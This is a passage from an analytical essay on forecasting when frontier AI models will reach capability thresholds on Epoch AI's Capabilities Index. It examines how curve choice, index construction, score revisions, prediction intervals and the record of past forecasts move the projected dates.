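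The combined model has now been fairly tested. In the model, reasoning was at half its ceiling in June 2026, so it could at most double the horizon after that. Basic ability was well past its inflection point and could add less than a doubling. The model therefore allowed the horizon to rise less than fourfold from June onwards, and probably not much more than twofold.

The record ECI score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November. Up to three of those points may come from Epoch AI's change of method, since GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169 between versions. By the 2025 conversion formula, a gain of 8.5 to 11.5 points multiplies the time horizon by roughly four to six. The conversion is unreliable at such high scores, but the horizon clearly grew. The record rose by the equivalent of 20 to 28 points a year over the five months, with no sign of flattening.

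Still, the failure of these two forecasts doesn't refute the idea behind them. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and didn't present their dates as rigorous. An S-curve fitted before its inflection point nearly always misplaces the ceiling, because the early part of the curve contains little information about where it will level off. This is a reason to distrust any specific estimate of the ceiling, including a distant one.

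### Limits on computing power and one-off gains

The curve could level off if training compute grew more slowly. Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family and estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 capability units, or 9 ECI points. If training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points.

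At 7 points a year, the frontier would rise from 174 to 200 by July 2030. The estimate is very uncertain, and its range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year gives dates from January 2029 to late 2037. Even these dates may be too early, because a shortage of computing power would also slow the search for better algorithms.

No such slowdown has yet appeared in the index. Extending the 2025 trend of 0.55 units a year from GPT-5 gives a score of about 166 or 167 for November 2026, and the actual record is about seven points higher. The limit could still arrive later. A forecaster who expects it should give a date and lower the growth rate from then on, because bending today's line without a date would hide the assumption.

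The 2024 jump may reflect large gains from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small start, which developers can't repeat. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a company's training compute, that share has little room to grow. dprkay suspects it may already be too high to double again.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist extended this argument in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, after METR's assessment came out. On this account, the frontier sped up in 2024 because OpenAI, whose models then dominated it, sped up. Anthropic's models showed no similar break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. The two breaks may therefore reflect one doubling at each company, from the same technique at different times, and not two successive doublings of the frontier's pace.

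If Anthropic's late adoption of reinforcement learning explains the 2025 break, we don't need to assume that AI was speeding up research, and we have no particular reason to expect a third break. This explanation partly fits METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's attribution of most of the current acceleration to AI, but that judgement relies on redacted evidence. Late adoption would give Anthropic a steeper straight line, while research that speeds itself up should make the line keep bending.

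Growth also doesn't have to slow after a one-off gain. The 2024 change brought both a jump and a steeper slope. The steeper slope has lasted for two years, which is evidence so far against the prediction that growth would fall back after the jump.

### Index points may not be equal steps

All of these arguments depend on a rise from 130 to 150 being the same amount of progress as one from 150 to 170. Critics of index trends object that the data don't establish this. The spacing comes from the logistic function in the formula, under which going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and put the models at different distances from each other.

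Stretching the whole scale, for instance by squaring the scores, does not change the predicted test results or the order of the models if the benchmark curves are changed to match. But it turns a straight line into a curve. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale.

For example, the 2025 conversion from index scores to time horizons puts GPT-5's score of 150 at 3 hours, Claude Fable 5.2's 174 at 125 hours, and a score of 200 at 7,000 hours. A straight line through the two models' index scores reaches 200 in March 2028, but a straight line through the same two models' time horizons doesn't reach the equivalent 7,000 hours until 2097.

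A slightly harder task can take a person many times as long, so measuring progress in hours of human work may overstate it as much as index points understate it.

The order of the models and the date of each record stay the same however the scale is stretched. A forecast date also stays the same if the forecaster stretches the curve and the threshold together. In the example, an exponential in hours reaches 7,000 in March 2028, the same month that the line in index points reaches 200. The choice of scale then depends on which one makes the trend easiest to predict, and forecasters can test that on past data. The index scale has done reasonably well since 2024, though its best lines have recently been too low.

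Claims of acceleration are less reliable. When the score rises over time, a bend in the trend at a certain date is also a bend at a certain score, so uneven spacing of the scale around that score could have produced it. Comparing how long two developers take to cover the same range of scores avoids this problem. If one takes a year to go from 140 to 155 and another takes six months, the second is faster however the scale is spaced.

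The different timing of the breaks at OpenAI and Anthropic counts against uneven spacing of the scale as the whole explanation, though the data are sparse. OpenAI's break came as its models went from about 129 points (GPT-4o) to about 138 (o1-mini). If uneven spacing in that range were the whole cause, Anthropic's models should have shown a break when they crossed it, before Claude Opus 4 reached about 141 in May 2025. But nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's break only later that year.

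Changes in the set of benchmarks could still make the trend more curved or straighter. As dprkay points out, people design benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. That could bias index scores towards a straight line, even if the underlying progress is accelerating or levelling off.

### The date under each curve

Every curve in the table starts at 174 on 9 November 2026. The rates at which growth doubles or halves are assumptions chosen to show the effect of the curve's shape.

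| Growth from November 2026 | Reaches 200 | Reaches 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 28 points a year and doubles every year | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| Constant 28 | October 2027 | July 2029 |
| Starts at 14 and doubles every year | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| Constant 19.6 (14 times METR's 1.4 for all developers) | March 2028 | September 2030 |
| Constant 14 | September 2028 | April 2032 |
| Starts at 14 and halves every two years | November 2029 | Never |
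| Constant 7 (training compute stops growing) | July 2030 | September 2037 |
| Starts at 14 and halves every year | Never | Never |

For a threshold as near as 200, the present growth rate matters more than whether the curve bends upwards. Constant growth of 28 points a year reaches 200 sooner than growth that starts at 14 points a year and doubles annually, though the accelerating curve reaches 250 first. A levelling curve is a bigger risk to the forecast because the frontier may never reach the threshold. If growth starts at 14 points a year and halves more often than about every 15 months, the frontier never reaches 200.

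A straight line is still the sensible default for the near threshold, and constant growth of 14 to 20 points a year gives dates from early to late 2028. A rate of 28, double the lower figure, is probably too high, because the fit that produced the 14 already includes several months of the faster period and METR found a smaller increase across all developers. But 2027 is a serious possibility that forecasters should show. Levelling curves deserve less weight than they did in February, but somewhat more for a threshold of 250 than for one of 200.

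New records will start to separate these cases fairly soon. Constant growth of 14 points a year would put the frontier score at 181 in May 2027, and constant growth of 28 would put it at 188. If growth halves every year, the score would be 180, too close to 181 to tell the two cases apart. By November 2027, the three scores would be 188, 202 and 184.

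## How the construction of the index moves the date

Every growth rate so far depends on taking the index scores as given. Those scores depend on which benchmarks are included, how many benchmark results a model needs to be included and what formula links capability to test results, and another team could reasonably have chosen differently. To test how much these choices move the date, a forecaster can keep the period and the curve fixed, rebuild the index with different choices and recalculate the date. The code for the 2025 index is public and each fit takes a few seconds, so testing a hundred versions takes minutes.

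### Taking benchmarks out

Ho and colleagues recomputed the capabilities and measured yearly growth a hundred times, each time dropping a random selection of benchmarks. Median growth was 0.54 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 using all 38 benchmarks, and the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 0.64. The interval corresponds to 10.2 to 15.2 ECI points a year. At those rates, the frontier would go from 174 to 200 between August 2028 and June 2029.

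The ten-month range is rough because changing the set of benchmarks can also stretch the scale. This changes the growth rate, but not the date if the threshold stretches with the scale. Some of the spread in growth rates may therefore have no effect on the date. Anyone repeating the test should rescale each version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, then compare dates instead of growth rates.

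Random removal is also a weak test. The 38 benchmarks included four mathematics tests: GSM8K, MATH Level 5, the competition paper and FrontierMath. A draw that drops ten benchmarks at random removes all four only about three times in a thousand, so a hundred draws reveal little about an index without mathematics. Removing a whole subject at a time would be a stricter test. Even a stricter test can't show the effect of benchmarks that nobody has built, and Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

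### Benchmarks that developers report

Developers can train for a test or publish only their flattering results. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had reported a score with benchmarks on which none had. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they limited both groups to tests from 2024 onwards. That left nine reported benchmarks, and they chose the ten unreported ones that covered the most models.

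Models scored 0.12 capability units, or about 3 ECI points, higher on the reported group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The average p-value was 0.22, so the difference is not statistically significant. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect.

A constant gap of 3 points would lower the record from 174 to 171 and move the projected date for reaching 200 from October to the end of December 2028. A widening gap would be worse because it would also inflate the growth rate, and the test did not cover this case. WeirdML, one of the unreported benchmarks, showed no speed-up in Epoch AI's April study. One benchmark is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to fit the trend separately on benchmarks that developers don't report.

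### Changing the reference points, the formula and the entry rule

Ho and colleagues also replaced WinoGrande with other reference benchmarks, and the estimates barely moved. A new reference mostly shifts or stretches the scale, so it too is harmless if the forecaster converts the threshold to the new scale. Forgetting this conversion is a real risk because Epoch AI says it may revisit the two scores that fix the ECI scale.

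Suppose the index were rescaled so that GPT-5 moved from 150 to 160 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 130. Every gap between scores would grow by half. The record score of 174 would become 196, growth would become 21 points a year, and the old threshold of 200 would become 235, still 22 months away. A forecaster who forgot to convert the threshold would expect the frontier to reach 200 in ten weeks.

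The formula's effect on the date is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and tested both versions by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them. The straight line accounted for 86.8% of the variation and the S-curve for 86.4%, too small a difference to show which is better. But the two can give different distances between models. On the S-curve, going from 73% to 88% on a benchmark is as big a gain as going from 50% to 73%, while on the straight line it is only about two-thirds as big. Ho and colleagues compared how well the two versions fit, not the growth rates they give, so the test doesn't show that a forecast date would stay the same if the formula changed.

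Lowering the number of benchmarks a model needs also left most capability estimates similar, but it produced more outliers. Outliers distort a frontier trend more than an average, because a model that scores too high by chance becomes a record-holder, while one that scores too low drops out. Epoch AI's current rule guards against this by requiring four scores between 10% and 90%. However, the rule can delay the data forecasters need, since a strong new model could have a dozen results near 100% and still not qualify until someone runs it on harder tests.

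### How one test can count twice

The index uses one overall score per benchmark instead of the answers to individual questions. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, therefore counts as a single result for each model. Splitting it into two tests of 8,000 questions each would produce two results and roughly double its weight in the fit, without adding any information about the models.

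Suppose a model's coding test implies a score of 170, its mathematics test implies 164, and both tests have the same slope. The index would put the model at about 167. Splitting the coding test in two would raise the score to about 168 and move the forecast date by nearly a month.

An index can include several tests of the same ability even if nobody split a test on purpose. The 2025 index, for example, included HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and CommonSenseQA 2, which all test everyday common sense. Ho and colleagues suggest fitting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks, but many benchmarks lack published results for each question.

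Giving one subject extra weight matters because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found two main patterns in benchmark scores. The first is general capability, which is roughly what the index measures. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. In the 2025 fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

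The weight given to each skill can change which model holds the record. For example, model A might score 170 for coding and 160 for vision, while model B scores 164 and 168. If the two skills have equal weight, B leads 166 to 165. If coding has three-quarters of the weight, A leads 167.5 to 165.

### Milestones in one field

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to read field scores such as the 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering in Lee's breakdown of GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the model's capability, using its results in one field. A mathematics score of 170 means that Astra did as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to, so the score compares Astra with other AI models rather than with mathematicians.

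If Astra's scores rise 14 points a year from early September 2026, they would reach 200 in October 2028 for mathematics and at the end of March 2029 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher software engineering score, 167, which brings that date forward to January 2029. A forecast of a software milestone should therefore start from the best software score, even if another model has the highest overall ECI.

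A bigger problem is that Epoch AI scales the field scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If models were improving twice as fast at mathematics as at software engineering, the two field indices would still climb together, and extending them would not show that the software date was too early. The field indices can still show a sudden jump, or one company's models gaining ground in a field. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's mathematics gap may be narrowing, with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both within a point of their general scores. To estimate growth in one field, a forecaster needs a separate index built only from that field's tests, with its own threshold.

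The general ECI barely covers some fields. It contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a cybersecurity score. Using the general index to date a hacking milestone therefore means assuming that hacking skill improves at the same rate as AI capabilities overall.

### When old scores change

A data vintage is the index as computed on a given day. A model's index score can differ between vintages even when nobody has retested the model, because the fit estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. The 2025 fit estimated 253 quantities from 1,324 benchmark scores, only about five scores for each. New results for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which changes the estimated capabilities of other models that took the same test.

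When Ho and colleagues added about a hundred results from before 2023, GPT-5's score fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62, although GPT-5 had no new results. The gap between them shrank by 6%, and the gap between o1 and GPT-5 shrank by about 5%. Most of the change was therefore a uniform compression of the scale, which the ECI would remove because it fixes two scores.

GPT-6 Astra's score changed more, from 166 in September to 169 by November. The most likely cause is the switch to a new statistical method, although new test results may have contributed. The old method minimised squared errors, so an error of one percentage point counted the same at 98% as at 50%. Epoch AI's current method assumes much less noise near the top of a benchmark, so an error of that size at 98% counts roughly thirteen times as much as one at 50%.

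On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 3.3 ECI points. The new method gives weight to that difference, which had almost no effect under the old one. Astra has several scores close to 100%, so its position should change.

A three-point revision to the last score in a trend can move the forecast date by six months. GPT-5 scores 150 in both versions of the index. If Astra scores 166, a line through the two models rises 14.9 points a year and reaches 200 in December 2028. If Astra scores 169 instead, the line rises 17.7 points a year and reaches 200 in June 2028. Two models are too few for a forecast, but the newest models strongly affect any fitted line, and their scores are the most likely to change as results come in.

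Trends fitted to more models change less from one set of scores to another. Eight record-holders from GPT-4 to GPT-5 have scores both in the 2025 paper and in the table that Epoch AI published in September 2026. A straight line fitted to the eight rises 11.8 points a year with the paper's scores, converted to ECI points, and 11.6 with the September scores. The difference moves the date for a score of 200 by about two weeks. The agreement is partly automatic, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have the same scores in both sets.

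A line fitted to only the four reasoning models is less stable. It rises 13.4 points a year with the older scores and 14.6 with the newer ones, because the revision lowered o1-mini's score by 1.7 points and raised o1's by 1.5. This change in slope moves the forecast date by two months. Forecasts fitted to short periods are therefore more sensitive to score revisions, as well as to the choice of start date.

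A comparison between vintages should also use scores for the same model at the same reasoning setting. An older table from Epoch AI gives GPT-5 nano 138.8 at its "high" reasoning setting, and the September table gives it 141.1 without naming a setting. Some of that difference may come from what each table counts as one model.

The running case mixes two versions of the index, since the record of 174 comes from the November version and the growth rate of 14 points a year from the September one. If the new method raised Claude Fable 5.2's score by the same three points as Astra's, its score on the old version would be about 171, and the forecast date for reaching 200 would be two and a half months later. Forecasters should refit the whole series on the new scores and recalculate the threshold on the same version. They should also save a copy of the data they used, so they can tell later whether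 a forecast date moved because AI progressed or because old scores changed.

### The dates side by side

The dates below are when the index would reach 200 points, counted from early December 2026. The rows with a changed growth rate start from the record of 174.

| Change to the index | Points a year | Reaches 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the running case) | 14 | October 2028 |
| Random removal of benchmarks, low end | 10.2 | June 2029 |
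| Random removal, median | 12.9 | December 2028 |
| Random removal, high end | 15.2 | August 2028 |
| Eight record-holders, 2025 scores | 11.8 | February 2029 |
| The same eight, September 2026 scores | 11.6 | March 2029 |
| Four reasoning models, 2025 scores | 13.4 | November 2028 |
| The same four, September 2026 scores | 14.6 | September 2028 |
| Record lowered by 3 points | 14 | End of December 2028 |

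The eight-model and four-model rows differ mainly because they cover different periods, so only the comparison within each pair shows the effect of the vintage. Random removal has the largest effect of these changes, spreading the dates over ten months, but the choice of threshold moves the date far more.

### An index with a maximum score

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis has a maximum of 100, and the company replaces its tests from time to time. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the model's score as 61 on version 4.1.1, which combines nine evaluations. In September, the company gave the same model 53 on a different version. Its more recent lists include new or harder tests, such as a hard subset of the physics benchmark CritPt.

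Claude Opus 5 had scored 61 in July, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. A forecaster who plotted that score and then Astra's 53 would see capabilities appear to fall by eight points in under two months. Adding eight points to every new score wouldn't fix this, because a change of tests affects each model differently. The company would have to run the older models on the new tests.

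The choice of index also affects which models belong in a frontier trend. When Opus 5 was released, it led the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5, but on the ECI it scored about a point below Fable 5. Astra set a record on the ECI but only equalled Opus 5's July score on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index. A trend fitted to record-holders would therefore include Opus 5 but not Astra on the Intelligence Index, and Astra but not Opus 5 on the ECI.

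Part of a gain in the index can also come from a change in a model's behaviour. One component, AA-Omniscience, depends partly on how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra improved greatly on it, mostly because its hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while its accuracy rose only modestly. This improvement helps users, but a model can't repeat it many times.

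Even if the tests never changed, the ceiling on scores would make a straight-line forecast inaccurate. Suppose an index behaves like a single benchmark with WeirdML's slope and now stands at 61, while underlying capability rises by a steady 14 ECI points a year. The index would have stood at 34 a year ago, so a straight line through the two scores rises 27 points a year. The table compares that line with the S-curve.

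| Threshold on the bounded index | Wait on the straight line | Wait on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 90 | 13 months | 19 months |
| 95 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 99 | 17 months | 44 months |
| 100 | 17 months | Never |

The straight line reaches 80 only slightly too early but reaches 99 more than two years too early, even though the pace of AI progress does not change. An average of several tests would flatten less smoothly, as one test after another approached its maximum score.

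Old scores on such an index also need checking. In a forum reply to an analysis that used the Intelligence Index, YafahEdelman pointed out that some scores, especially those for older models, were estimates of unknown origin. The early part of the trend line therefore relies on numbers that nobody outside the company can assess.

A forecaster who has to use a bounded index should stay within one version, leave out the estimated scores and fit an S-curve to each test separately. This still works poorly near the top of the scale, where mistaking a score of 95 for 96 changes the date by two and a half months in the invented example.

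## Putting a range on the date and checking it against past forecasts

Choosing a threshold, a period, a curve and a version of the index gives a forecaster a single date. Each choice could have been different, so the date needs a range. Epoch AI publishes a range for future scores alongside its September 2026 trend. That range is a good starting point, but it covers only part of the uncertainty.

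### How Epoch AI builds its interval

The range is a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier model's score. If the method is sound, about nine in ten new record-holders should score inside it. Epoch AI builds the interval in three steps.

1. It makes 500 resampled versions of the index. Resampling, also called bootstrapping, means drawing a new dataset at random from the old one, so that some results drop out and others appear more than once, and then repeating the whole calculation.
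2. In each version it picks out the record-holders and fits a straight line to them.
3. Around each line it adds the scatter of the models, because even a perfectly known line would not predict the next score exactly.

In symbols, the chance that a frontier model released on date t scores y or less is

P(score ≤ y) = average over the 500 versions of F((y − a − bt)/s)

Here a and b are the line's starting level and slope in one version, and s is the typical distance between the models and that line. F is the Student t distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails that suits small samples. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the result.

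The line is at 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with an interval of 165.2 to 175.0. Most of that width comes from noise in the index. The 13 record-holders typically lie only 1.2 points from the line, and that scatter alone would give an interval of about plus or minus two points.

The interval is also lopsided, extending 3.6 points below the line and 6.2 above. One likely reason is that the 90% interval for o1-mini, the first model in the series, extends 3.7 points below its score but only 1.4 above. Resampling therefore tends to lower the start of the line, which makes the line steeper and the projected scores higher.

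### From a range of scores to a range of dates

Epoch AI's interval gives a range of scores for a given date. To get a range of dates for a milestone, the forecaster reads across the chart at the threshold score instead of up from a date. The upper edge of the interval gives the earliest plausible date, and the lower edge gives the latest.

The upper edge reaches a score of 174 around 11 November 2026. The line and the lower edge are still below 174 when Epoch AI's table ends on 1 January 2027, but by then they are rising 14.2 and 12.8 points a year. At those rates, the line reaches 174 in April 2027 and the lower edge in August. On 1 September, a forecaster could therefore have said with 90% confidence that a model would score 174 between November 2026 and August 2027.

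For 200 points, the same method gives a range of nearly 15 months, from May 2028 to August 2029, with the line crossing in February 2029. Dividing the December interval of 9.8 points by 14 points a year would give a width of only eight months, because that shortcut ignores how the interval widens.

The frontier moves only when somebody releases a model, which delays the crossing, but a model that scores above the trend can cross before the trend line does. Developers set 13 records in 21 months, and at that rate the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a net delay of about three weeks.

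### What the interval leaves out

All 500 lines are straight and start with o1-mini in September 2024. The interval therefore doesn't account for a bend in the true curve, a change of pace after the last model in the fit, or the possibility that a different starting date would have been better. It also leaves out the uncertainty in each fitted slope within its own version of the index, although 13 models are too few to estimate a slope very precisely. The usual statistical correction for this would make the late end of the range for 200 points about a month later.

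The interval also does not account for uncertainty about the threshold. Hong found that the two models at the top of the ECI both fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard, which resampling could not have revealed. A forecaster who quotes "90%" from this method should say that it applies to the date of reaching a given score and assumes the current linear trend continues.

### One range for 200 points

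A wider range has to combine the sources of error from the earlier choices. The wait is the remaining distance divided by yearly growth, so it is easiest to express each source as a factor by which it could lengthen or shorten the wait. A factor of 2 means that the true wait could plausibly be half or double the central estimate. If the sources are independent, their factors combine as

combined factor = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …))

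The central estimate uses a distance of 28.6 points, halfway between the distance from the fitted line (31) and the distance from the record (26). It uses growth of 17 points a year, the middle of the 14 to 20 range that the comparison of curves supported. That gives a wait of 1.7 years, to August 2028.

The four factors come from these ranges:

- **Where the frontier is now.** The distance could be off by about five points either way. A single model's score can be wrong by three, a new version of the index can move it by another three, and models scatter around the trend by two.
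- **Fitted period.** Reasonable starting dates within the reasoning era give 13 to 18 points a year.
- **Benchmarks in the index.** Dropping benchmarks at random gives 10.2 to 15.2 points a year.
- **Change of pace.** Growth could halve, as it might if training compute stopped growing, or double, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic. Treating half and double as the ends of a 90% range is a judgement, and nobody has measured it.

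| Source of error | Factor | 90% range for 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where the frontier is now | 1.19 | |
| Fitted period | 1.18 | |
| Benchmarks in the index | 1.22 | |
| Those three together | 1.37 | February 2028 to March 2029 |
| Change of pace | 2.00 | |
| All four together | 2.14 | September 2027 to July 2030 |

The combined range is 34 months wide, and the change of pace accounts for nearly all of it. Removing the first three errors completely would shrink the range only to 30 months, so better benchmarks and cleaner scores won't narrow this forecast much.

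The sources aren't fully independent, because a recent speed-up affects both the choice of period and the guess about future pace. The overlap has little effect, since dropping the fitted period from the calculation only changes the combined factor from 2.14 to 2.10.

On these assumptions, the frontier has about a one in six chance of reaching 200 before 2028 and a one in ten chance of not reaching it until 2030 or later. The method always gives a finite date, so the forecaster should state the chance of a plateau separately. A forecaster who sees a 5% chance that progress stops for good below 200 can't give any date by which the frontier is 95% likely to reach that level.

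For a real milestone, the threshold is uncertain too. The range of 183 to 211 suggested earlier for expert-level work leaves 12 to 40 points to go. The longest distance is 3.4 times the shortest, close to the fourfold difference between halved and doubled growth.

### The September trend against the November record

Epoch AI's September analysis used data up to 1 September 2026, so later models are a fair test of it. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November. For that date, the trend line was at 167.9, with an interval from 164.4 to 173.9. The record is therefore at the upper edge of the interval, and the trend line reaches 174 about five months later.

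Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the forecast and the result, which makes the comparison less clear. If Fable 5.2 gained one point from the change, about the average shift for strong models, its score under the old method would be 173, which is inside the interval. If it gained three points, as GPT-6 Astra did, its old score would be 171, less than three months ahead of the trend line. Roughly one in five new records should land at least that high.

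Astra is a cleaner test. The trend value for September, when OpenAI released it, was about 165 to 166, and Astra scored 166 on the old version, so the forecast was almost exactly right. Even its new score is inside the interval.

One result fell on the edge of the 90% interval, and another fell somewhere between fairly high in the range and just outside it. These two results aren't enough to call the interval too narrow, because even a well-calibrated 90% interval should miss one time in ten, including one time in twenty on the high side.

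### The forecast that missed reasoning models

Trend forecasts do worst when developers change how they build models. Ho and colleagues tested such a case by fitting a line to frontier models up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models came out, and comparing it with the following year. The line was too low, and every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. They call this cutoff in some sense maximally pessimistic because they deliberately placed it right before the change.

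They describe the shortfall as slight. With Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, it can be much larger, depending on where the line starts. A line through the five record-holders from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 2.3 points a year and predicts a score of 131 for August 2025, with a standard 90% prediction interval of 126 to 137. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150, far above the interval.

If the line starts one model earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which came out 18 days before GPT-4 and scored 110, the slope rises to 9.3 points a year. The prediction for August 2025 becomes 140, and the error shrinks from 19 points to 10. Much of the improvement was luck, because one weak early model happened to steepen the line just before progress actually sped up.

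### Straight lines tested a year ahead

Trend forecasts are much more accurate within the reasoning era. The table below repeats a simple test using the September 2026 scores. For each record-holder from the third onwards, the test fits a line to all the reasoning records up to that model's date, extends it exactly one year, and compares the result with the record at that point.

| Records up to | Models fitted | Forecast a year ahead | Record on that date | Error |
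|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3 | 159.8 | 158.6 | 1 point too high |
| April 2025 | 4 | 162.2 | 158.6 | 4 too high |
| June 2025 | 5 | 162.6 | 162.5 | Almost none |
| August 2025 | 6 | 164.3 | 162.5 | 2 too high |
| October 2025 | 7 | 164.3 | 166 | 2 too low |
| November 2025 | 8 | 165.7 | 174 | 8 too low |

Lines fitted to as few as three models were usually within two points a year later, and two points is about seven weeks of progress. The April 2025 error would have been much smaller if measured a week later, when GPT-5.5 Pro raised the record to 161.7. Only the last forecast failed badly. If the change of method raised Fable 5.2's score as much as Astra's, that forecast's error would be five points on the old version of the index.

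This test is easier than forecasting in real time because the fits use Epoch AI's later revisions of the scores and assume that a forecaster in early 2025 already knew September 2024 was the right starting point. The six forecasts also share most of their data, so they provide less evidence than six independent forecasts would.

### Forecasts for agents in early 2026

A forecaster can also use a general measure of capability to predict scores on a particular benchmark. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two predicted scores directly, one from a model's training compute and one from its release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve.

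One of the two general measures tried was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and choose the better one. The other was the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between models. This combination is similar to a capability index.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points on the benchmark.

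| Step in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using the principal component as an intermediate step cut the error of a date-based forecast by about a third. This is some of the best direct evidence that a composite measure helps with forecasting. But some test windows covered only two months, and each included few frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be over a year or more.

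For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings, which were available for nearly all frontier models. They predicted January 2026 scores on three tests of AI agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, they expected 54% from a simple set-up and 87% from the best available tools and prompts. On Cybench, a hacking test, they expected 55% and 66% respectively. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, they expected 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline.

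Claude Opus 4.5 reached 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified in late November 2025, according to *The November Revolution* (2026), a narrative account of that period. That was about eight points below the 87% forecast for the best set-ups, about five weeks before the forecast date. The forecast was probably too high, although Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because almost all their data came from models that predated reasoning models.

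Faulty test questions could explain part of the miss. The S-curve had an upper limit of 100%. If a tenth of the problems had wrong or unfair grading, the limit would be 90%, and a forecast of 87% would fall to about 78%.

The set-up mattered more than any of the statistics, so a published date for a benchmark score means little unless it specifies the set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026 with the best set-ups, but not until January 2028 with a simple one.

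Their date ranges were also wide. The 95% interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best set-ups ran from October 2025 to September 2027. For matching experts on RE-Bench, it ran from August 2025 to May 2033. All the ranges extended further toward late dates than early ones, as they should when the forecaster divides the distance to a milestone by an uncertain growth rate.

### An outcome with a 4% chance

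In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published forecasts from its full model of AI research. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large or larger by November.

This looks like a serious failure, but the outcome was inferred, not measured. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of a doubling, which on a log scale means an AI speed-up of 2^0.8, or 1.7. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's range for the total acceleration, 1.3 and 3, gives AI speed-ups of 1.2 and 2.4. The August model may have been fine if the true speed-up was near 1.2, but it was even further off if the speed-up was near 2.4.

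Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion. Still, the size of their revision shows that a range only a few months wide is not credible, because a single report can move the central date by a year or so. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, all the forecasters on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

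### How other forecasters did

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, checking 18 months of predictions. Todd had forecast AI progress himself. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done well.

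Todd's own misses were large. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. The outcomes of three of his other forecasts fell within his intervals.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

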